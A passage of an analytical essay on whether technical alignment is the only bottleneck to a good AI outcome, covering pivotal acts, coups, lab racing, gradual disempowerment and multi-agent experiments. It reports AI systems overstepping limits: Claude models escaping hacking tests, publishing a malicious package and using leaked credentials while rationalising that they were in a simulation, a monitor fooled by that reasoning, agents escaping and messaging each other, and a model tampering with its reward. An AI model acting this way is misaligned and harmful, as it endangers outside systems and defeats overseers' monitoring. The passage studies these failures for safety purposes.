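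The best reply came from a commenter who agreed with Critch about the harms but didn't think people who favor pivotal acts were committing a fallacy. In this commenter's view, they are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions to act. Telling people that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care about the danger. Another commenter described a trade-off, which Critch welcomed, in which a group with less political ability needs more technical ability and vice versa. A group that could build a flawless superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's permission, while a ruler with unlimited political power could stop AI without any technical breakthrough.

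The dispute therefore depends on a political forecast, and events since 2022 give Critch some support. MIRI's updates page mentions calls by the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown of the industry. People inside the companies can evidently be persuaded, but a call for a slowdown is far from a rule that binds every developer in every country. Critch's alternative also needs time. Legislators can respond to the alarming demonstrations if they come years before the takeoff, but demonstrations in the first week of a three-week takeoff would come too late to help, and the pessimists' case would be much stronger.

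### Would the leader use a method that worked?

Even if researchers find a working method before the takeoff, the leading developer still has to recognize it, and MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would. Few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and many have strong incentives to oversell their own. The people in charge would also have to be willing to reject every proposal if none was good enough. MIRI cites OpenAI as a warning. In July 2023, the company announced a team to align superintelligence and admitted that its current techniques would not scale that far. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Jan Leike, who had led it, accused the company of giving it far too few resources. MIRI opposes what companies like OpenAI are doing and chose the example accordingly, but it shows that a company can publicly admit a problem is unsolved and then disband the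 team working on it.

The developer also has to pay for the method, perhaps in time. The lag-attack-defense model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much time it can spare. If the leader spends *x* days making its AI safe before it starts preparing an attack, it still wins as long as

x + A < L + D,

where A is the attack time, L the lag and D the rival's defense time. In the example with a 60-day lag, the leader can spend up to 57 days on safety, ignoring the uncertainty in each figure.

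The premises about time and rivals are therefore in tension, because a leader that no rival can threaten has time to stop and check its AI. Both premises can still be true if failures give no warning, if the AI is already out of control by the time anyone wants to stop, or if the leader wrongly thinks that its rivals are close. Developers have a reason to make that mistake. Fortune (2026), in a report on the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, describes the theory that a company should develop powerful AI first because no rival will act as responsibly. A company that believes this will worry that a less responsible rival might overtake it during any month it spends on caution.

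Even if everything else goes well, alignment also depends on whether the leader adopts a method that works. Suppose the 0.2 chance of alignment is a 0.4 chance that a method exists in time multiplied by a 0.5 chance that the leader uses it, and the other three conditions stay at 0.9. Raising the first chance by 0.1 then raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.036, while raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.029. Alignment as a whole would still be the bottleneck, but technical research would be only slightly more valuable than getting the leader to use its results.

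The leader must also prevent its model from being stolen. MIRI calls AI companies generally lax about information security, without going into detail. Theft can eliminate the lag behind the leader, as the previous section explained, but only if it happens early enough. Thieves who need two months to get the stolen model running will be too late if the takeoff lasts three weeks. Theft can also undo alignment, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. The AI would then serve the thieves, or nobody if they lacked the method that had made it safe.

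### Whom would an obedient AI obey?

If the leader uses the method and keeps the weights, it will have a superintelligence that follows its instructions, which solves the technical problem of alignment in the narrow sense. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

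Even dictators currently need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI that was better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace many of them. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. The AI workforce of an army or government might be loyal only to the person at the top. Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to detect. And a few people might have exclusive access to the AI most useful for a coup, because their project is ahead of all the others or because they control it from within.

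Making AI more obedient can make each of these dangers worse. An unreliable AI might fail at the coup, expose it, or keep the power for itself, and the plotters could hardly ask human staff to check on it without revealing the plan. A method that guaranteed obedience would remove these risks for them. It would also help anyone trying to build in a secret loyalty, which works only if the AI stays loyal to the person it secretly serves through every test and update.

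A fast takeoff with one leader also makes exclusive access to the strongest AI more likely. In Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the risk factors include automated AI research and rapid AI improvement. Automating the research means fewer people have to know about it, and rapid improvement soon gives the people inside the project far stronger AI than anyone outside has. That gap is supposed to protect the leader from its rivals and so remove the need for defense and coordination, but it also makes shared power less likely.

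Better alignment could even bring no benefit. Suppose a cheap and reliable method doubles the chance of alignment from 0.2 to 0.4, but would-be dictators find it so useful that the chance of shared power, given alignment, falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The chance of getting both is 0.18 before and after. These numbers are invented, and a real method might reduce the chance of shared power much less, but someone who holds the one-bottleneck view has to argue that it would.

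MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, could require it to refuse to help with extreme power grabs, even legal ones. The details of such a requirement are difficult to work out. For example, an AI told to obey both the United States Constitution and the president needs a rule for orders that might violate the Constitution, including how sure it must be before it refuses. Choosing that rule is a political decision, even though training the AI to follow it is technical work. Other people would also need a way to verify that the developer had used the rule, since it may be meant to restrain the developer's own leaders.

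A defender of the one-bottleneck view could answer that a dictatorship is still better than extinction. Yudkowsky counts alignment as a success if anyone survives. By that standard, shared power is not necessary, so the case for a single bottleneck is much stronger. Some of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about whether a good outcome requires only avoiding extinction or also avoiding a permanent dictatorship.

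### Which problems can wait for aligned superintelligence?

The fourth premise implies that people should postpone work on every problem except alignment until they have an aligned superintelligence to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting makes sense for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, extra manual searching for drugs today helps only for the short period before that happens. But they argue against waiting when a problem may arise before AI can handle it, or when the best chance to act may be gone by then. The table applies their reasoning to several examples.

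| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs | Yes | AI will soon make today's extra effort unimportant |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should learn about it now |
| Highly destructive weapons | Perhaps not | They could arrive before superintelligence can help to control them |
| Seizure of power by people | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the winners would then control the superintelligence |
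| A deal between rival countries to share power | No | Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign |
| Settling other star systems | If a ban holds until then | An early ban on sending probes would leave time to get advice |

Seizure of power is the most serious challenge to the one-bottleneck view. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of an AI taking over by itself, because an AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. Those people would then decide what any later superintelligence worked on, and they would be unlikely to ask it to remove them from power.

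The deal between rivals depends on neither side knowing who will win. If the United States and China each thought they might lose, both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Other opportunities disappear because institutions are slow. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives will mostly have been appointed or elected before then. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the last significant international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and that countries are now setting the first norms for autonomous weapons.

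They mainly discuss a century of technological progress packed into a decade or less, which could be much slower than a takeoff of a few weeks. In a faster takeoff, an early problem has less time to do damage before a superintelligence can help. Three weeks is too short to build a large drone army unless the factories already exist, but it is also too short to hold an election or negotiate a treaty. A very fast takeoff makes it safer to postpone work on the risks from some new weapons, but more dangerous to postpone deciding who will control the AI.

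Even an aligned superintelligence can help only if people use it. Procurement and data privacy rules often prevent government workers in sensitive areas from using the best available models. Leaders may also reject correct advice because they dislike it, as they do with human experts. And developers could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence that still flatters its users or helps politicians pursue their narrow interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to work on these problems now, so that useful advice reaches decision-makers in time.

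### The extra assumptions

Alignment can be hard, and a single developer can be far ahead, without technical alignment being the only bottleneck. Four other things must also be likely:

1. The leader recognizes a working method and uses it, even at the cost of part of its lead.
2. The leader stays beyond the reach of its rivals. Nobody steals the weights early enough to catch up or sabotages the project, and the leader can either stop later projects or withstand them.
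3. The people who control the AI don't use it to seize power, or the AI refuses to help them. Anyone who counts every outcome with survivors as good can drop this assumption.
4. Any problem that cannot wait for a superintelligence has been solved by then, or is too small to spoil the outcome.

The view also assumes that governments won't agree to halt AI development before the takeoff. If they might, work on such an agreement could be worth more than work on alignment.

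Whether alignment is the bottleneck depends on how likely the four assumptions are compared with the chance of finding an alignment method. Suppose the chance of finding a method is 20%, and each assumption has a 60% chance of holding if everything before it has gone well. A small increase in the chance of finding a method then raises the chance of a good outcome three times as much as the same increase for any one assumption, so alignment could reasonably count as the bottleneck. But even if researchers were certain to find a method, the chance of a good outcome would be only about 13% (0.6⁴). It would be about 66% if each assumption instead had a 90% chance of holding.

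## Why does a slow takeoff with many developers add conditions?

A slow takeoff with many developers weakens the case for a single bottleneck in two ways. Extra time may make alignment more likely, because developers can watch weaker systems fail and correct what went wrong. Extra actors and extra years also create ways to fail even if every AI obeys its owner. Either effect can occur without the other. A lone developer that moved slowly could learn from failures without having any rivals. Ten developers in a three-week takeoff would be rivals with almost no time to learn.

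The many-bottlenecks view needs both effects, because alignment remains the main bottleneck unless people also get much better at it. In the invented figures for the slow case, defense and coordination each had a 0.6 chance of success and shared power had 0.7. If alignment had stayed at 0.2, as in the fast case, the overall chance of a good outcome would be only 5%, and raising alignment by 0.1 would still gain three times as much as raising defense or coordination by 0.1.

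### What the failures of 2026 taught

Several AI systems failed in public in 2026 without doing lasting damage, which gave developers a chance to learn, as a slow takeoff is supposed to allow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a piece of secret information on a target machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

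Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It opened an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic accepted that reasoning and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. Researchers can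 investigate this way only when they have a full record of a real failure and the freedom to study it.

The two companies most affected both changed how they work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in hacking tests of unreleased models and a new monitor that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task will often look for a way around the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed the escape of OpenAI's own agents, described in the previous section. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its strong models' written reasoning whenever the models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alarms,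 staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The models also show signs of improvement. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, so it can't be sure why the newer models do better. But it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces the problem.

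However, even companies that were trying to learn did so slowly. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much this mattered. There is time for delays of this length in a takeoff of several years, but not in one of three months.

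The rules that bind every company changed less. On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the standards include protections against models entering systems without permission, and that the president plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating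 them.

Even the existing reviews were hard for outsiders to judge, because the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI was still confidential. Earlier in September, a coalition had asked the president to release it in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Anthropic had said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to pace development across the industry, but the accord didn't provide one. Companies had changed their own procedures within weeks, but after a year of public failures they still had no shared limit on speed.

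### Would a stronger system fail in the same way?

Lessons from weak systems help only if strong systems fail in similar ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that future incidents may look different from those of 2026. The most worrying difference would be concealment, because a system that falsified its record, or behaved well until it was sure of succeeding, would leave investigators much less to study. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in its four incidents, so investigators could compare what each model had done with what it had written.

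The incidents already show some of this difficulty. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage by reading a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's arguments that it was in a simulation. The newer models are also hard to assess because they took harmful actions in the simulated copy only after stating, correctly, that it was a simulation. Their 30% rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often they would attack a target they had identified as real.

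On the other hand, the 2026 failures were worse versions of failures Anthropic had already seen. Earlier models had rationalized bad conduct and taken reckless shortcuts, and Anthropic had reported both in its published safety reports. This supports the hope that problems appear in a mild form first. But although Anthropic knew what kind of problem to expect, its tests before release did not show how serious the problem had become, partly because none of them combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no legitimate solution.

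Developers can also produce failures on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, all from its real training materials. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Researchers can use such a model to study the effects of bad training before those effects appear in a released model, but they can only reproduce causes they have thought of.

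So more time probably makes alignment more likely, and how much more depends on how many of the serious problems appear early. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks takeoff speed also changes which alignment research is worth doing. None of this evidence rules out Yudkowsky's fear that the worst problems will first appear in a system able to hide them, and anyone who shares that fear can still think alignment is the bottleneck.

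### Why labs race through a danger they all see

More developers can also undo the benefit of extra time, because each has a reason to use less of that time than it could. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a few competing labs that each divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so the labs choose only how fast to go. A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, every lab ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a large commercial prize, which labs that finish earlier are more likely to win.

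Speed is dangerous in the model because safety knowledge builds up with time. At each level of ability, a lab that hurries knows less about how to control its system. Slowing down also adds risk, since the lab spends more months with a dangerous system, but with Gan's inputs the extra knowledge matters more.

Gan then asks how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. The measure is the reduction in cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. If the labs moved together under a common rule, they would accept another month whenever it reduced this total by at least *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A lab that is racing accepts the month only if the reduction is at least

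Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The cost of waiting is multiplied by *N* because a lab that slows down alone removes only its own part of the industry's danger, while it bears its own delay in full. The other term is the market share it expects to lose. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for each month of delay as the labs would demand together.

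| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

One responsible lab can't achieve much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Extra safety work also achieves less without a common rule. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, they all respond by racing harder, and the chance falls only to 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which audits safety but leaves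 speed to each company, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, so the race adds 21 percentage points of risk rather than 69. The 69-month takeoff is an extreme case in which labs spend less than 0.1% of their computing power on research. This result depends partly on the model ignoring what customers lose by waiting for better AI. The model also omits foreign rivals, which could make a domestic rule much less attractive.

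In Gan's model, coordination becomes a separate condition because there are several developers, however long the takeoff lasts. Gan also varies the length of the takeoff at full speed while keeping the reward for a head start the same. In a nine-month takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 77% if labs race and about 10% if they follow a common rule. In a 36-month takeoff, the figures are 66% and about 4%, so coordination lowers the risk by more than 60 percentage points in both cases. The number of labs matters much more than the length of the takeoff. With a single lab, the formula above reduces to *r*, so a lone developer would choose the cautious pace without any rule.

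A defender of the one-bottleneck view could correctly point out that the catastrophe in Gan's model is a failure of alignment, since Gan takes the danger to be AI that pursues the wrong goals. Coordination and alignment are therefore hard to separate when labs race. But a rule about speed reduces the risk most in the model, and no lab can obtain such a rule through better research.

### Companies that no longer need people

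Competition could also end badly even if every AI obeyed its owner. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells a story of this kind about what he calls the production web.

The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Soon the most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate and deliver faster than companies run by people. Some mine materials, some supply electricity, and others use robots to build whatever the rest need. Together they can keep going without buying anything from the human economy, and they retire their remaining workers on generous terms.

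People have some warning, because they can see that the companies have become hard to understand. But the companies are also producing enormous wealth, and nobody is sure whether stopping them would do more harm than good. Any company that slowed down to serve people better would lose business to the others. The web of companies keeps expanding until it uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

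Critch argues that some social processes continue regardless of who takes part in them. If a company's board dismisses an automated manager for being too ruthless, a rival that keeps one gains an advantage. Fixing the aims of a single AI therefore doesn't change the direction of the economy.

The production web would take years to develop, even with very capable machines, because companies would have to adopt the software, lose customers to one another and build supply chains that do without people. In a three-week takeoff, whoever controlled the first superintelligence would have settled the outcome long before that. The production web is also only a story, and several of its steps are open to doubt. For example, governments regulate pollution and land use today, and Critch has to assume that they would fail to do so when the stakes are far higher.

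### When the economy, culture and state stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason why governments might fail. It argues that large institutions serve people reasonably well partly because the institutions need them. People can vote, protest and choose what to buy, but they also do the work that institutions depend on. As AI replaces that work, institutions can ignore people with fewer consequences.

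Companies now need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. If AI does most jobs, wages and ordinary people's spending will make up a smaller share of the economy. More production will then go to what AI owners or AI-run companies want to buy. People could become richer for a time while losing influence over what the economy produces.

In government, AI could replace many soldiers and civil servants, as in the coups described earlier. If a state could also raise its revenue from AI companies, it would need few taxpayers and have less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers often depend little on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them.

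Culture has depended on people because ideas, songs and political movements have so far spread through human minds. Ideas that badly harmed everyone who held them had trouble lasting. If AI systems write most of what people read and provide much of their company, ideas can spread because AI systems repeat them or because they hold people's attention, whether or not they benefit people.

These changes would make one another worse. Companies with few human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that relied on those companies for revenue would be inclined to pass them. AI-written media could persuade voters that nothing was wrong. People usually protect themselves from a failing institution by using another, as when voters elect a government to restrain companies, but that doesn't work if all the institutions are failing in the same way.

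This danger doesn't fit neatly into the four conditions, so it is better to add a fifth, that people keep enough influence to correct their institutions. Unlike a failure of shared power, this danger could leave even the rich and the politically powerful with little control. If the fifth condition has a 70% chance of holding, given the other four, the chance of a good outcome in the slow case falls from 0.176 to about 0.12.

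The likelihood of this fifth condition is hard to estimate. The dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, but people have sometimes kept rights after losing economic importance. Retired people, for instance, do little paid work but have great political influence in many democracies. However, other people in those societies do work, and no state has yet stopped needing nearly all its citizens.

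### Could aligned advisers prevent this?

Christiano replied to Critch that people with aligned AI would be much harder to lead into such a trap. An owner could ask an AI adviser where the production web was heading. The adviser would warn that everyone, including the owner, was likely to die, and suggest what to do about it. Voters could get equally good advice about laws, and governments about treaties. AI could also make agreements easier to negotiate and check. If the advisers gave no warning, or the companies' systems carried on against their owners' wishes, Christiano would regard that as an alignment failure, and so part of the original problem.

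This reply is strong against the parts of the story in which people don't notice what is happening, but weaker where they notice and still have reason to continue. In Gan's model, the labs know exactly how large the danger is and still race, because each would lose by slowing down alone. An adviser loyal to one lab could honestly tell it to keep racing. The labs need an agreement that binds all of them. Advisers might help them reach one, but somebody still has to enforce it.

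Timing is another difficulty, because an adviser can help people use the power they have but can't replace power they have already lost. Workers who understand the danger while companies still need their labor can strike or vote for new rules. Even accurate advice may be useless if it arrives after companies and governments have stopped needing them. Christiano's reply therefore works best if people get trustworthy advisers early and those in power allow everyone to have them.

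Many people might also rely on advisers that share the same few underlying models. Advice that is good for each person can then be bad for the group. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared AI agents with 240 people who had to choose between roads. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding the less crowded road. The average journey took under an hour for 129 of the people but for none of the agents. The effect depended on the message, as groups of agents running the same model mostly spread out well when they received only a tip about the road.

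*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests a simple remedy. In its experiment, groups of nine agents had to share two services that could complete eight jobs between them. The agents saw the same evidence of spare capacity, reacted alike and left some of it unused. Giving each agent a different number led to markedly better results in two models than giving the whole group the same number, though the overall rate at which agents chose each service barely changed. These experiments are small puzzles about traffic and queues, but they show that a group of sensible advisers can need some variety built in deliberately.

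### Two experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test more directly whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one Claude agent or to a team of nine (one project manager and eight programmers). All agents in a team ran on the same model and worked toward the same goals.

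In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the patients provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

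The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested only single agents, or teams on only one task, could not have reliably predicted how a team would behave on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the sepsis result came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers in a team each received one piece of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but they explained much less of the gap in the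 news task.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With both measures, the sepsis teams were about as safe as single agents, but in the news task, one model's teams still trailed single agents by 8 points. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

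Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as correct, but they don't show that it was the best trade-off between missed cases and money. A team that misses more cases also spends less. However, the teams didn't reach their result by openly deciding that money mattered more. Often, no agent had checked how the finished program affected patients.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people, which is closer to a world with many owners. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users compete for a shared resource and could all benefit from a compromise. One agent served all the users in some runs, while in others each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

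| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers' release deadline | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible plan | 81% | 92% |
| Fully booked clinic, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

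In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

The groups failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, agents became passive as the group grew. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Some other models instead killed or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times in each run. The personal assistants often acted before reading their messages. The agent placing the order had seen the important request in only about half to two-thirds of cases, although another agent had nearly always sent it.

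Messaging didn't always help. In matched runs in the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another did better than those that could (81% versus 70%). The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes, which may have been enough to coordinate.

Simple changes recovered much of the lost performance, but each setting needed a different one. Adding three instructions about urgent bookings raised the clinic teams' success across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Blocking the assistants from placing an order while they had unread messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Putting one assistant in charge of placing the order had almost no effect, but a leader who ranked jobs by value was the most effective solution for the computing budget.

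### From nine agents to a society

These experiments support one step in the argument for many bottlenecks, that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. They provide much less evidence about how often this would happen in a whole society. The teams had at most a few dozen agents, and most worked on one task for hours of simulated time. A society has courts, prices, reputations and years to notice that an arrangement isn't working. It also has powerful groups that profit from bad arrangements and defend them, for example by lobbying to keep the rules as they are, and the experiments didn't include such groups.

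The comparison with a single agent can also mislead. One agent that takes everyone's requests and decides for all of them is efficient when it controls only a clinic's calendar. Giving one AI or one company that position in the world would solve many coordination problems but risk permanent rule by whoever controlled it. The experiments measure what groups lose by having several decision-makers, but not how much this protects them from a bad one.

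If three sentences of instruction can fix a problem, fixing it is a necessary condition with a high chance of success, so it isn't a bottleneck. But in every repair, a researcher outside the group saw the whole result and had the authority to change the rules. A company can fill that role for its own agents. Competing companies and countries have nobody in that role unless they agree to create it, and the attempt may fail if one of them prefers to attack with its AI.

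## Can many aligned AIs protect the world from a few dangerous ones?

If many developers build powerful AI, some will probably get alignment wrong, and some owners of obedient AI may be willing to attack with it. A common hope is that safe systems will outnumber the dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as police officers outnumber armed robbers. Whether outnumbering them is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have equal resources.

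### How many systems have to be aligned?

In a simple model, ten AI systems have equal strength and the same chance of being aligned, and each developer succeeds or fails independently of the others. The table gives the chance that enough of the systems are aligned, for three meanings of "enough".

| Chance that each system is aligned | At least one aligned | At least five aligned | All ten aligned |
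|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.9999 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.0016 | one in ten billion |

If one dangerous system can destroy everyone, all ten systems must be aligned. Even if each developer has a 90% chance of success, the group will fail about two times in three. If five aligned systems can contain the other five, the same developers are almost certain to succeed. If defense is so easy that one aligned system can protect humanity from nine hostile ones, people have a 65% chance of being protected even when each system is probably misaligned.

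Adding more systems makes these differences larger. With fifty systems, each aligned with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them are aligned is about 0.5%. If safety requires only half to be aligned, extra systems help as long as each is more likely than not to be aligned. If each is aligned with probability 0.6, the chance that at least half are aligned is 83% with ten systems and about 98% with a hundred.

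Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment that belongs in the bottom row, in which each AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. They conclude that a world with many superintelligences is probably safer than one with a single superintelligence. They think humanity could survive if a critical mass of the systems were aligned, and that even a weak human side might have influence in a coalition, as small states do. The main danger they see is a long war between AIs in which people die as bystanders.

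A large population of AIs protects humanity from the bad luck of having no aligned ones. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 35% chance that none out of ten will be, whereas about a hundred out of a thousand will be. But a tenth of the systems is enough only if defense is easy or the hostile majority has reasons to bargain. Large states bargain with small ones because they want things like ports, minerals and votes in international bodies, but superintelligences might not want anything that people could withhold.

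### When the systems fail together

The table assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently, which may be far from true. Developers read the same research and use similar training methods, and thousands of customers may run copies of one model. In the extreme case, all ten systems share one design and are either all aligned or all misaligned. Every entry in the top row is then 0.9 and every entry in the bottom row is 0.1, so ten systems are as safe as one.

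Partial sharing also affects the risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the ten systems share whatever decides their alignment, and that otherwise they are independent. If each system has a 0.9 chance of being aligned, the chance that fewer than five are aligned rises from about 1 in 7,000 under full independence to 1 in 20. If all ten have to be aligned, sharing raises the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.62, because the systems are more likely to succeed together as well as fail together.

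If AI systems share one design, alignment can become the bottleneck again, even in a slow takeoff with many developers. Raising each system's chance of being aligned from 0.9 to 1 then raises the chance of having enough aligned systems by the full 0.1. If the systems are independent and five aligned ones are enough, the same improvement adds almost nothing, and effort is better spent on other problems. With a shared design, a second approach to alignment is also valuable, even if it is no better than the first, because it might work where the first fails.

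Rivals tend to converge on similar designs, as the main air forces of the Second World War did when they all flew metal monoplanes. AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026, which is weak evidence of a common fault in how companies train agents, since two companies are a small sample. One advantage of a shared design is that a repair that works for one developer should work for all of them. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a fault that makes systems hide their aims could spread to every developer before anyone does.

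### Obedient AIs in many hands

Even if all ten systems are aligned in the narrow sense of obeying their owners, any of them will attack if its owner tells it to. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* originally argued that in a slow takeoff, the first developers of such AI probably wouldn't use it for a pivotal act. Their AI would be too weak for anything exotic, so they would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, which could fail or escalate into nuclear war. Without a pivotal act, AIs that can improve themselves would spread to more and more owners, until one of them told an AI to hide, build up its strength and take over. After discussing the post with readers, Herd came to think this danger was so obvious that the first groups with such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

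Herd compares a world with many owners to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd predicts that there will be no next round, because the first owner to attack will probably win. This gives ruthless owners an advantage, since they will attack while better people are still hoping for peace.

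The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, nine owners have about a 60% chance of at least one within ten years. With a hundred owners, an attack in that time is practically certain. A small group might avoid attacks through restraint for a while, and Herd agrees that a handful of AIs under different governments could coexist, though not indefinitely. He notes that the world has so far survived nuclear weapons with only nine countries holding them. With many owners, people would have to be able to survive attacks, since they couldn't count on preventing every one.

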